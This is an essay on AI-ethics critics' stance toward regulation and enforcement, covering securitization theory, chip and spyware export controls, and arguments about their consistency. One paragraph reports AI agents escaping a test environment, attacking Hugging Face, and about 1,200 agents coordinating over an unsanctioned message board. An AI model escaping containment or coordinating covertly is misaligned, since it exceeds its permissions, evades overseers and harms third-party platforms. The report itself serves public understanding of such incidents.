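# Are AI-Ethics Critics Consistent in Wanting Strong Regulation but Rejecting Security-State Enforcement?

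## The critics and what they ask the state to do

Many critics of the AI industry want governments to take strong action against the companies that build AI, and some say nobody should build artificial general intelligence. They are accused of inconsistency for also opposing or distrusting the monitoring, export controls and treaty enforcement that a binding limit on AI development is usually thought to need.

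These critics belong to a loose tradition called AI ethics. They judge AI mainly by the power it gives a few corporations and by the harm it does now to workers, people subject to automated decisions, and places that host data centers. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google fired her in December 2020. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, wrote *The AI Con* and host a podcast against AI hype. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West direct the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit where Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist.

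Another group fears existential risk, the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently wrecks its future. The critics call these people "doomers". Both groups distrust the AI companies and have asked governments to restrain them, so outsiders tend to see the two groups as natural allies. The critics mostly refuse the alliance, for reasons that bear directly on the charge of inconsistency.

As working definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system meant to match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans across nearly all of them. The developers have not settled on a definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft sets the mark at $100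 billion in profits, according to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) deliberately decline to define the term because they think the shared word hides real disagreement about what researchers are trying to make. A legislature that wanted to forbid AGI would have to pick a definition, and a profit figure would be poorly suited to a criminal statute.

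So people who draft rules usually choose something narrower. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for officials to certify some as "covered frontier models" and requires 30 days of security analysis before their general release. A compute threshold is a rule triggered by the number of computing operations used to train a model. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal to stop short of AGI, proposes two. It would require developers above the lower threshold to meet international standards, forbid anyone to cross the upper one, and let an agency reduce the upper one when better algorithms get more out of the same computation. An export control forbids the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or requires a license for it. In AI, export controls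 have mostly applied to specialized chips.

### Why Gebru and Torres reject AGI

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in the journal *First Monday*, makes this tradition's fullest case against building AGI. Émile P. Torres is a philosopher and historian who for about a decade identified with several of the movements the paper attacks. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, according to the introduction to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

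The letters stand for seven overlapping ideologies. Transhumanists think people should use technology to enhance themselves, and extropianism is an early, libertarian-leaning form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to rapidly surpass human intelligence and want to steer that transition. Modern cosmists envision minds spreading through space. Rationalism here means the online community devoted to better reasoning, much of it preoccupied with AI. Effective altruists try to do the most good with given resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future.

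Gebru and Torres trace the TESCREAL bundle to Anglo-American eugenics by way of transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), lists what Gebru and Torres think the seven ideologies share: roots in eugenics, overlapping membership, a belief in coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes that show in a fixation on IQ, and backing from billionaires who have put in tens of billions of dollars. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative about the people it covers, and a common ancestor is weak evidence of what a present-day engineer believes.

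The paper's argument about safety is independent of the genealogy. An engineer who tests a system starts with a statement of its purpose, which determines what inputs it will meet, which outputs count as correct and what an error would cost. The tests then sample those inputs and check the outputs. AGI has no such statement because it is meant to do anything. Gebru and Torres therefore argue, in the abstract reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that undefined systems "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". They are claiming that nobody could write the tests, not that AGI would fail them. They propose building well-scoped systems, each designed for a stated task and testable against it.

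Gebru (2026) illustrates the argument in *Frugal AI*, an interview that AI Now published in February. Older speech recognition software misheard words, but Whisper, an OpenAI model for both transcription and translation, sometimes invents whole passages. It turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into one about a man with "a terror knife" who killed a bunch of people. Gebru says doctors use Whisper for patient notes, which nobody can check if the recording isn't kept. She argues that ChatGPT "is never going to be safe" because it can take any input and produce any output, whereas the relation between input and output in ordinary speech recognition is known in advance.

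The Whisper case supports Gebru's argument less clearly than she suggests. Transcription is a defined task even when a broader model performs it, and a hospital could compare a few hundred transcripts with their recordings and turn the product down. But the hospital cannot vouch for the same model in all the other jobs that people will find for it. That part of her argument holds, and it is an objection to a small chatbot that already exists but not to an enormous model built only to forecast the weather. A compute threshold would cover the weather model but not the chatbot. Someone who accepts Gebru's reason for abandoning AGI therefore has no particular reason to favor compute thresholds, the legal rule most common in proposals to stop AGI.

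Gebru and Torres end their paper by urging researchers to work on defined tasks, not by asking for a legal rule. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, including Gebru's longtime collaborator Margaret Mitchell, likewise address the research community. A person can think nobody should build a technology without thinking the state should stop those who try. That position may be uncomfortable to hold when the companies concerned have shown no sign of listening.

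### The pause letter and the licensing debate

In March 2023, the critics turned down their first large public chance to endorse a halt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023), and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

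In support, the letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major. The four replied publicly on March 31 (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as systems for marking synthetic media, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They thought that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to trust a text generator too much and to blame the machine for what its owners do.

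In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the four critics argue that regulation should aim at transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. To enforce these demands on companies, a state would need inspectors, subpoenas and fines. But labor departments and consumer regulators already have such tools, and none of the three aims requires a government to find out who is training which models in a warehouse overseas. The four mostly attacked the case for the pause, so a reader could think that they might have accepted a pause for better reasons.

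Sarah Myers West raised doubts the same year about licensing as a method of regulation. Many speakers in the 2023 debate wanted the government to license AI developers, and several companies welcomed the idea. West told The Verge, in remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduces, that licensing might become "some sort of superficial checkbox exercise" in which a company would say it had its license, carry on as before and face no real liability when a system went wrong. She also thought that the industry's talk of AGI pushed accountability into the future. Her complaint about licensing was that it might demand too little of the companies, which is not an objection to state power.

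### The demands of 2026

Although models were far stronger by 2026, Gebru asked almost nothing of legislatures in her February interview that year. She wants small models for particular jobs, made by organizations that know the people they serve. Her examples are Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which gathers Māori speech to revive the language and refused to license the data to an American company, Lesan for Ethiopian languages, and Ghana NLP for Ghanaian ones. Investors told some of these groups to close when Meta announced a model covering two hundred languages. Gebru proposes that the groups form a federation, sharing data among themselves and offering customers a single interface, so that someone who needs both Ghanaian and Ethiopian languages needs only one connection.

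DAIR is building its own computing cluster on the same principle. It estimates that $400,000, spent once, buys computing that would cost almost $2 million a year to rent from a cloud company. This looks like a sensible way to escape dependence on Amazon and Google, but it is a very weak way to end the pursuit of AGI, because a rival product does not stop OpenAI or anyone else from training the next large model. Gebru says she is not counting on the big companies to change course. If she thinks the large models can never be safe, she does not say in the interview who should stop them.

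AI Now asks for more from government. A $17 billion settlement by Meta prompted Democracy Now! to interview Amba Kak on August 27, and the headline gave her view that the time to regulate AI is now, "before it's too late." Two days earlier, Bloomberg had reported Myers West's view that concrete benchmarks matter most in getting the rules right. The AI Now Institute lists both among its press appearances. The call for benchmarks fits Myers West's earlier worry about licensing, since a license tied to a measurable standard is harder to reduce to a checkbox. The institute has since grouped its demands as a "zero-trust" agenda, which belongs with the antitrust reply.

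Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI, has made the most specific complaint. She told The Intercept in September that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes" when lives are at stake. She also told The New York Times that AI companies often ignore safety and security protocols long established in other industries. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April, she objected that the restriction kept independent experts from checking the company's claims. In each case she wants outside scrutiny of the kind that regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants treat as standard.

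Khlaaf is also wary of claims that AI has escaped human control. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and she told NBC News that the problem was giving the AI "a task with poor parameters". This explanation is close to the argument about unscoped systems, but it may be incomplete. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated over an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Poor parameters may explain how the episode began, but the coordination is still just as worrying.

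In June Khlaaf also warned in *Communications of the ACM* that the data behind frontier models, much of it scraped from the web or bought from brokers, gives them capabilities that help states to monitor people. Khlaaf, the critic who most wants someone outside the companies to judge their systems, therefore also fears what governments will do with those systems. The charge of inconsistency starts from this tension. But she can consistently want inspectors at OpenAI and oppose intelligence agencies monitoring everyone's phones, unless somebody shows that the inspection cannot work without the surveillance.

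### Bender, Hanna and Maréchal on Bernie Sanders

In late April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of billionaires and for decades an ally of organized labor, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. The participants included Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two scholars from China. Sanders asked the state to stop the AI companies, saying that one might have expected a pause in AI development by now and an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

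Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, went through clips of the panel on May 4 with Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University who had published an essay on tech policy and fascism that day. They were appalled and mocked the panel a good deal, but they also raised several distinct objections.

The critics' plainest objection is factual. They say superintelligence is made up. Bender thinks it is "never gonna happen", and Hanna argued that high scores on coding tests show little about work in the real world. Maréchal granted that a superintelligence which took control and led to extinction would be bad if it were possible. The disagreement with Sanders is thus partly about what machines can do, and the critics are vulnerable on that point. When Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write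 almost all of their code, Hanna called it "bullshit". By the autumn it was true of at least one of them. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reported the figure from the company's securities filing. Writing code does not amount to superintelligence, but each time a claim like Krueger's comes true, it becomes harder to oppose a halt on the grounds that AI is weak.

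The critics' point about responsibility does not depend on forecasts. Maréchal observed that nobody in a debate over nuclear weapons credits the bombs with intentions; people decide how many to build and whether to use them. She said that talk of runaway AI assigns agency to an imaginary being instead of to those who build, sell and profit from the product. Hanna objected similarly to Krueger's emphasis on autonomous agents, since an official or manager has to connect an agent to a critical system before it can do damage there. This is a good reason to hold builders and buyers liable, but it is no argument against forbidding them to build. A ban with penalties for executives would put responsibility where Maréchal wants it.

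Hanna's more practical complaint was that the fight over SB 1047 crowded out rules on discrimination, labor, copyright and data transparency. The California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Legislatures do have limited attention, but California enacted a law on training-data transparency, AB 2013, in the same session.

Maréchal directed her sharpest criticism at progressives in Washington who propose allying with the doomers because the same policies would serve both. She said this is impossible because the existential risk is fictional. That doesn't follow, since a rule requiring outside testing protects against discrimination even if some of its supporters voted for it out of fear of extinction. Her argument about money and influence is stronger. Effective altruists are funding primary campaigns, fellowships and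 think tanks, and a junior partner in a coalition may find its own concerns left out of the final bill.

Bender also disliked the treaty analogy because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. But when Hanna read out an op-ed by two Palantir employees lamenting that activists and local officials were fighting data centers, she broke in to say that the fight "is great". A town council that refuses a building permit uses coercive public power to limit AI, but it does so openly and without an intelligence service. It is unclear how far such refusals could add up to a limit on AGI, but support for them shows that the hosts do not object to state coercion as such.

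### Who wants a halt, and from whom

Torres differs from Bender and Hanna on the danger itself. In a Washington Post piece, reported in Tangermann's *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, Torres argued that a superintelligence could cause our extinction and that we should be very concerned. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, asks what would be bad about it. Some thinkers hold that the only wrong is in how people die out, others count the lost future as a further loss, and a few would welcome extinction. Given these arguments, Torres cannot dismiss a halt on the ground that the threat is imaginary.

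The biographical article *Émile P. Torres* lists a moratorium on development among the ideas with which Torres came to oppose techno-optimism. Torres's own words about means are vaguer. In February 2025, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025), Torres suggested that a calamity of the industry's own making, such as widespread job losses, might "finally galvanize people to push back" against the worldview of those in charge. The remark expresses a hope about public anger but includes no statute, agency or treaty for turning that anger into action. If Torres wants a moratorium with legal force, Torres has more need to explain how to police it than Khlaaf or Myers West, whose recorded demands a government could meet while AGI research continued under stricter rules.

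Gebru wants AGI abandoned, a larger aim than anything in AI Now's 2026 statements, but she looks to researchers and small organizations rather than the state to bring that about. The critics who ask the most of the state are therefore not the ones with the most radical aim. Combining Gebru's aim with Kak's demand for regulation does not yet show that any one critic is inconsistent.

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, would not ask the state to control AI. In *Resisting AI* (2022) he argues that AI suits the habits of bureaucracies that sort people and exclude some of them, and he looks to workers' and people's councils instead of regulators. The charge of wanting strong regulation while rejecting the state's means of enforcing it therefore does not apply to him. He does face the practical question of how a council of nurses or warehouse workers would stop a company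 whose chips are in several countries.

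## What makes enforcement securitized

Most proposals for enforcing a limit on AI fall somewhere between an inspector at OpenAI and an intelligence agency that monitors everyone's phones. For example, a civilian official might check where a company has sent its chips, but do so on national-security grounds and without publishing the results. The term "securitized" comes from a theory that is more useful for describing how politicians talk than for judging what inspectors do. Critics who distrust securitized enforcement therefore need to say which of its features they distrust.

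### Security as a speech act

The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that calling something a security problem is an act, like making a promise. A government that calls something a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver had Cold War Eastern Europe in mind. Communist leaders tied public order to their own survival, so reformers had to keep their demands below the level that leaders would treat as a threat and crack down on. Western governments tried to raise that level by giving the regimes fewer excuses to crack down. Wæver called this goal "less security, more politics".

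For the same reason, Wæver doubted that environmentalists gained much by calling pollution a security issue. The label mobilizes people, but it also puts the state in charge and suggests that the answer is defense. Security politics also usually involves a contest of wills, but most polluters do not intend the damage. People who present AI as a security threat tend to name an opponent with a will of its own, such as China or a runaway machine. Maréchal objected to the Sanders panel partly because she rejected the idea of a runaway machine.

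Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) turned the idea into a method for telling securitization from ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) collects the book's definitions. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a species. If an audience accepts the claim, that acceptance legitimizes measures outside normal rules and procedures. Without it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

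By this definition, Sanders and his guests made at most half of a securitizing move in April. They said AI threatens humanity's survival, but they asked for a pause and a treaty, and a treaty that the Senate debates in public is normal procedure. A ban on superintelligence is not securitized just because its sponsors fear extinction.

The definition works less well when a legislature grants unusual powers through its normal procedures. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research, describes Basaran's work on airport holding zones for migrants, which governments created through ordinary laws. The review also questions who counts as the audience. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. Some security practices need no speech. Balzacq, whom the review also discusses, found that connecting the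 EU's databases extended security officials' reach by bringing people who had worked on other problems into the same system.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies securitization theory to 25 American texts by officials, technical experts and journalists. It distinguishes securitization by threat, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, from securitization by risk, which justifies precautions against harm that may come later. In normal politics, people weigh a problem against other things they value. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. When the researchers labeled the report's passages by theme, 10.67% of the labels concerned militarization and 3.34% concerned regulation. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 1.60% concerned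 militarization and 20.32% concerned regulation.

They conclude that a duty to report on the training of large models fits within normal politics, as similar duties do in aviation and medicine. But they think that registering, monitoring and controlling every AI system above some level of capability would probably require securitization first. This matters because a binding limit on AI might depend on such controls. The inference is doubtful, though, because the US Food and Drug Administration registers drug makers, inspects their factories and keeps unapproved drugs off the market without needing a declared emergency.

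Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk because it leads to routine management and makes it easier for countries to cooperate. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are more worried about it. A threat has a fairly direct cause, whereas a risk lies in the conditions that might make harm possible, and officials can always find more conditions to watch. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to surveillance of the whole planet. The conditions for building superintelligence include chips, electricity and published research, so a critic can reasonably ask supporters of a ban where the monitoring would stop, even if those supporters describe the risk calmly.

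### Justification, institution and instrument

The word "securitized" can refer to the reason for a measure, the body that runs it, or what officials do. These don't have to go together, though people often assume they do.

National security can even be an argument for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians invoke competition with China to argue against regulating AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race, but the moratorium never became law. Abiri thinks security requires stronger rules instead. Both sides appeal to national security, so the appeal alone is weak evidence of how much enforcement someone wants.

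A civilian agency can also act for security reasons. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule meant to stop Chinese companies, among others, from training advanced models on American chips in foreign data centers. The bureau cites threats to national security, but the rule requires businesses to investigate their customers and find out who owns them. The rule took effect on publication, before public comment, so the security justification came with a shorter procedure even though enforcement is civilian.

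Conversely, an intelligence agency can do something harmless. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, but much of its work is publishing advice that companies are free to ignore. It has less power over the average restaurant than a local food inspector does.

The same word can lead to different policy instruments in different countries. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appeared near each other more often than chance would predict in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in the EU's texts, "robustness" in American ones and "stability" in Chinese ones. The Chinese result is a little hard to compare because *anquan* means both safety and security. Still, governments that all promised to keep AI safe might enforce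 that promise differently, with the EU certifying products and China policing content.

### Sorting policies by their wording

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (July 2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues tested whether AI policies fall into distinct categories. They chose 91 policies, mostly American: 10 on antitrust, 28 on industrial policy, 19 on national security, 14 on civil and human rights, and 20 on safety. They interviewed 24 experts, defined 31 topics, such as export controls and testing requirements, and grouped the topics under the five categories.

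They then divided the policies into 1,854 overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converted each passage and definition into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. The researchers measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between vectors. For each topic, they kept only a policy's best-matching passage, and they combined the weighted results into scores from 0 to 100.

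Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest in their own category, and antitrust policies were the most distinct. But the 20 safety policies scored higher on average on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). The EU's AI Act scored 61.41 on safety and 52.89 on national security, while the AI provisions of an American defense authorization act scored 52.69 on safety and 60.21 on national security. The researchers also ran the method on 883 other American policy documents and found the same overlap between safety and national security.

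Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as a real feature of AI policy, but some of it comes from their definitions, since both categories include cybersecurity. The scale also separates policies poorly. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which targets the power of large platforms, scored 50.31 on antitrust, and the American defense provisions scored 49.29. How separable the categories look depends heavily on the scorer. When the researchers gave the same task to commercial chatbots, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 scored the Digital Markets Act at 100 on antitrust and almost nothing on industrial policy.

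A more basic limitation is that the scores measure a clause's subject matter, not its legal force. A clause that exempts AI companies from antitrust law could score as highly as one that breaks them up. The study gives some support for treating antitrust as a separate approach, but it offers no way to tell a safety inspector from a security agent, because that depends on the powers each one has.

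### Five questions about a power

Five questions bring out the important differences between enforcement instruments: who holds the power, whether officials watch firms or people, what justifies the measure, whether courts and the public can review it, and whether officials may reuse the information for other purposes. The comparison below applies these questions to four instruments, using American practice as the model for the three that already exist.

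| | Tax audit | Nuclear safety inspection | Bulk communications surveillance | Chip location check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power? | Tax authority | Civilian safety regulator | Intelligence agency | Chip maker, export agency or both |
| Firms or people? | Both | Firms | People | Mostly firms, if limited to data-center chips |
| What justifies it? | Public revenue | Mainly public safety | National security | Mainly national security |
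| Can courts and the public review it? | Courts can; the public sees little | Courts can; most reports are public | A secret court can; the public sees very little | Depends on the law |
| May officials reuse the information? | In cases listed by law | Much of it is already public | Under rules that are largely secret | Depends on the law |

Nuclear inspection is the least securitized of these examples, even though a reactor accident can be catastrophic. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant in the country and publishes most of their reports, so a severe hazard evidently does not require secrecy about everything. The commission does keep some findings secret, such as weaknesses in how a plant guards against attack.

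A tax audit reveals far more about private life, though it looks harmless by comparison. American law forbids the tax authority to share people's returns except for listed purposes, but in April 2025 the authority agreed to give immigration officials the addresses of certain taxpayers, and lawsuits followed. This is an example of function creep, the later use of a power or a body of data for purposes other than those that justified it. Function creep can happen even when a civilian agency does the enforcing.

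Bulk surveillance does badly on all five questions. The National Security Agency collected records of a large share of Americans' phone calls under a business-records law that Congress had passed in the normal way. A secret court approved the collection after hearing only from the government. Analysts were supposed to search the records only for terrorism inquiries, but in 2009 the court found that the agency had been breaking the rules for years. Congress ended the program in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed it. Nearly all of the objection to the program would have remained if a civilian agency had run it, so which agency is in charge is probably the least important of the five answers.

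The chip check is harder to classify. A chip could exchange timed signals with a server to show roughly where it is. The check would resemble an inventory if the rule covered only expensive data-center chips and the maker reported only missing ones. But if the rule also covered gaming computers and every location went to the government, the check would reveal where people live. A critic who opposes chip checks in general may be right to fear that the narrow version would grow into the broad one, but should say so, because the technology alone does not determine whether a check is securitized.

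### Export controls on spyware

Spyware, which secretly takes data from a person's phone or computer, is the most difficult case for anyone who rejects export controls outright, because human-rights groups have themselves campaigned for such controls. In 2014 Amnesty International helped found the Coalition Against Unlawful Surveillance Exports, which wanted governments to restrict the trade. In its 2020 report *Out of Control*, Amnesty described sales of surveillance technology to China by companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands, and called on the EU to tighten its rules.

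The EU did so in Regulation 2021/821, which covers "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. The regulation can require a license even for a surveillance product not on any control list, if the authorities tell the exporter that a buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter whose own checks point to such a use must inform the authorities. Amnesty, the digital-rights group Access Now and others called the agreement a missed opportunity because they thought it controlled too little.

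In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List. American suppliers need a license to send controlled goods or technology to a listed company, and *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (Techdirt, 2021) notes that applications for these two would face a "presumption of denial". Unlike the European rule, which restricts what surveillance companies may sell, the American listing restricts what they may buy. NSO's exports need permission from Israel's defense ministry. Amnesty supported a lawsuit to make the ministry revoke NSO's export license, but the judge closed the hearing to the public, and the court rejected the case in July 2020.

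The five questions have mixed answers for the American listing. The Commerce Department publishes the list, but a committee that includes the Defense Department decides who goes on it. Officials monitor firms and do not need to collect anyone's messages. The legal ground is national security or foreign policy, even when the complaint is that governments have spied on journalists. Review is weak because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from the usual right to challenge an agency in court. A listed company mostly has to ask the same committee to reverse its decision.

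The Commerce Department now uses the Entity List well beyond its original purpose. It created the list in 1997 to hinder the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In 2019 it added SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese AI companies, over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. NSO's listing is another case of function creep, and Amnesty had good reason to welcome it.

The same flexibility allows a government to do nothing. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials could also leave a spyware company off the list for diplomatic reasons.

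Spyware controls remain in use, but their reach is limited. The European Commission issued guidelines for exporters in October 2024. A year later, American investors bought control of NSO while it was still on the Commerce Department's Entity List. In September 2026, members of Congress asked the department to add Appin, an Indian hack-for-hire company, to the list, according to Techdirt's *entity list* page. The market is much larger than these companies. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) traces connections among 435 entities in 42 countries.

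Anyone who welcomed NSO's listing cannot consistently oppose export controls in principle, or object to one merely because it rests on national security or because courts have little say over it, since both are true of the listing. They can still oppose a badly drafted rule. When the Commerce Department proposed controls on hacking tools in 2015, security researchers protested that they would need licenses for their everyday work, and the department withdrew the proposal. But Amnesty and Access Now do not speak for Gebru or Bender, so this argument applies only to critics who supported their campaigns.

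The comparison with AI chips is uncomfortable for those critics because the November chip rule gets almost the same answers to the five questions as NSO's listing. The differences are that the chip rule applies to companies from whole countries rather than a named offender, and that it aims to deny computing power to rivals of the United States. A critic may well think that aim is bad, and can consistently oppose the chip rule for that reason while supporting the spyware listing. But that is an objection to the government's goal, not to export controls as a means.

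## The charge of inconsistency, premise by premise

People who accuse the critics of inconsistency can grant that the critics' goal is a good one. They object that the critics refuse what the goal requires. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The critics want a binding limit on AI development, meaning a legal rule that forbids some development and carries consequences for breach.
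2. Such a limit needs monitoring, export controls and treaty enforcement.
3. The critics reject these.
4. So the critics will an end and refuse its necessary means.

Supporters of a ban often supply the second premise themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want an international treaty against it. They write in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "Monitoring is necessary. Enforcement is necessary." Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought*, in Astral Codex Ten, summarizes a 2023 debate on pausing AI among people worried about existential risk. The participants broadly agreed that governments would have to track powerful chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out, but they disagreed about whether this could work and whether it was wise.

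The third premise does not hold for at least one writer on the left. *The left should start taking AI capabilities seriously*, an August 2026 post on the blog One Thousand Means, proposes placing government officials inside AI laboratories with the power to stop dangerous activity. It also considers confining the most advanced development to a single publicly owned laboratory. One reason it gives is that the United States could not otherwise prove to China that it was keeping to an agreed slowdown. Its author shares the critics' hostility to the companies but blames Gebru and Bender for the left's neglect of what AI can do.

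### Versions of the charge in print

The argument does not seem to have appeared in print in full. The four lines above are reconstructed from remarks that different writers have aimed at different people.

Dan Kagan-Kans probably came closest to making the charge in 2026, in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*. He complains that left-wing intellectuals have decided to hate AI, mock it and ignore it all at once. On their view, he writes, "if AI is fake, nothing needs to be done except dispel the myth". He also asks whether treaties could slow a race to superintelligence, and says that hardly anyone on the left is giving the question serious thought. He discusses Bender and Hanna at length, so he is writing about the right people. But he accuses them of not wanting to act, whereas the charge of inconsistency requires them to want a binding limit. If he is right, the first premise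 is false and they are not inconsistent.

In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data center construction. About a week later, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause depends on an enforceable international treaty, because chips, money and researchers would otherwise move abroad. He expects the broad coalition against AI to care much more about jobs, wealth and the environment than about treaties, so safety advocates would get "a pause, but perhaps not the export ban".

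Leicht's argument thus uses the first two premises but replaces the third with a prediction about legislative bargaining. He does not single out the AI-ethics critics. His example also fits the prediction imperfectly, since the Sanders bill, as he notes, includes export controls on chips. He thinks the controls would fail anyway, because supply chains can move and buyers abroad can pool the chips they already own.

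ControlAI, a group campaigning to prohibit superintelligence, makes a similar complaint about data center bans. Its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* calls a purely domestic ban "unilateral disarmament" and adds that a plan cannot prevent superintelligence if it leaves adversaries free to build it. This criticizes the ban's supporters for choosing a means too weak for their goal, which is different from criticizing them for refusing a necessary one. ControlAI still thinks it would be good for a single country to ban superintelligence itself, so it evidently does not regard every national ban as pointless.

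Conservative writers have accused Sanders of defeating his own purposes. Anang Mittal, a former Republican congressional staffer, argues in *Bernie Sanders's AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* that a pause would require officials to classify forbidden activity, measure dangerous capabilities and decide who deserves an exception. The largest companies would help write the definitions and could easily afford to comply, he says, so the proposal "would formalize the oligopolies" that Sanders "claims to be against". Mittal compares it with India's License Raj, a permit system that was supposed to restrain big business but ended up protecting it. A Townhall column likewise accuses Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of protecting "the very incumbents they claim to despise".

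This objection would be more damaging to the AI-ethics critics than the charge of refusing the means, because opposition to concentrated corporate power is central to their politics. It is strongest against a pause with exceptions, because a halt that applied to everyone would freeze the leading companies' advantage but also take away the next product their investors are paying for.

Brian Chau makes nearly the reverse accusation in From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*. Chau opposes the safety advocates' plans but grants that they target AI companies and hardware makers and leave ordinary users alone. He writes that the "AI Ethics" crowd wants to crack down on what AI produces, which nobody can tell apart from what people write and draw themselves. On this account, the critics are too comfortable with state power. The account fits their recorded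 demands poorly, because although marking synthetic media concerns output, outside testing, labor protections and disclosure of training data do not.

The older quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety was about which risks deserve attention, rather than about enforcement. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Deborah Raji had accused safety groups of diverting attention from harms such as biased algorithms to speculative risks. Transformer's 2024 article *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written from the safety side, argued in reply that industry lobbyists were the real threat and that both camps had supported the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order. Neither measure banned training large models, which may be why the two camps had little reason to argue about how to enforce such a ban.

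### Contradiction and incoherence

The critics' two positions don't logically contradict each other. A country could forbid AGI and keep its intelligence agencies out of the matter, and if every company obeyed the law, the critics would get both things they want. A problem arises only if a company disobeys.

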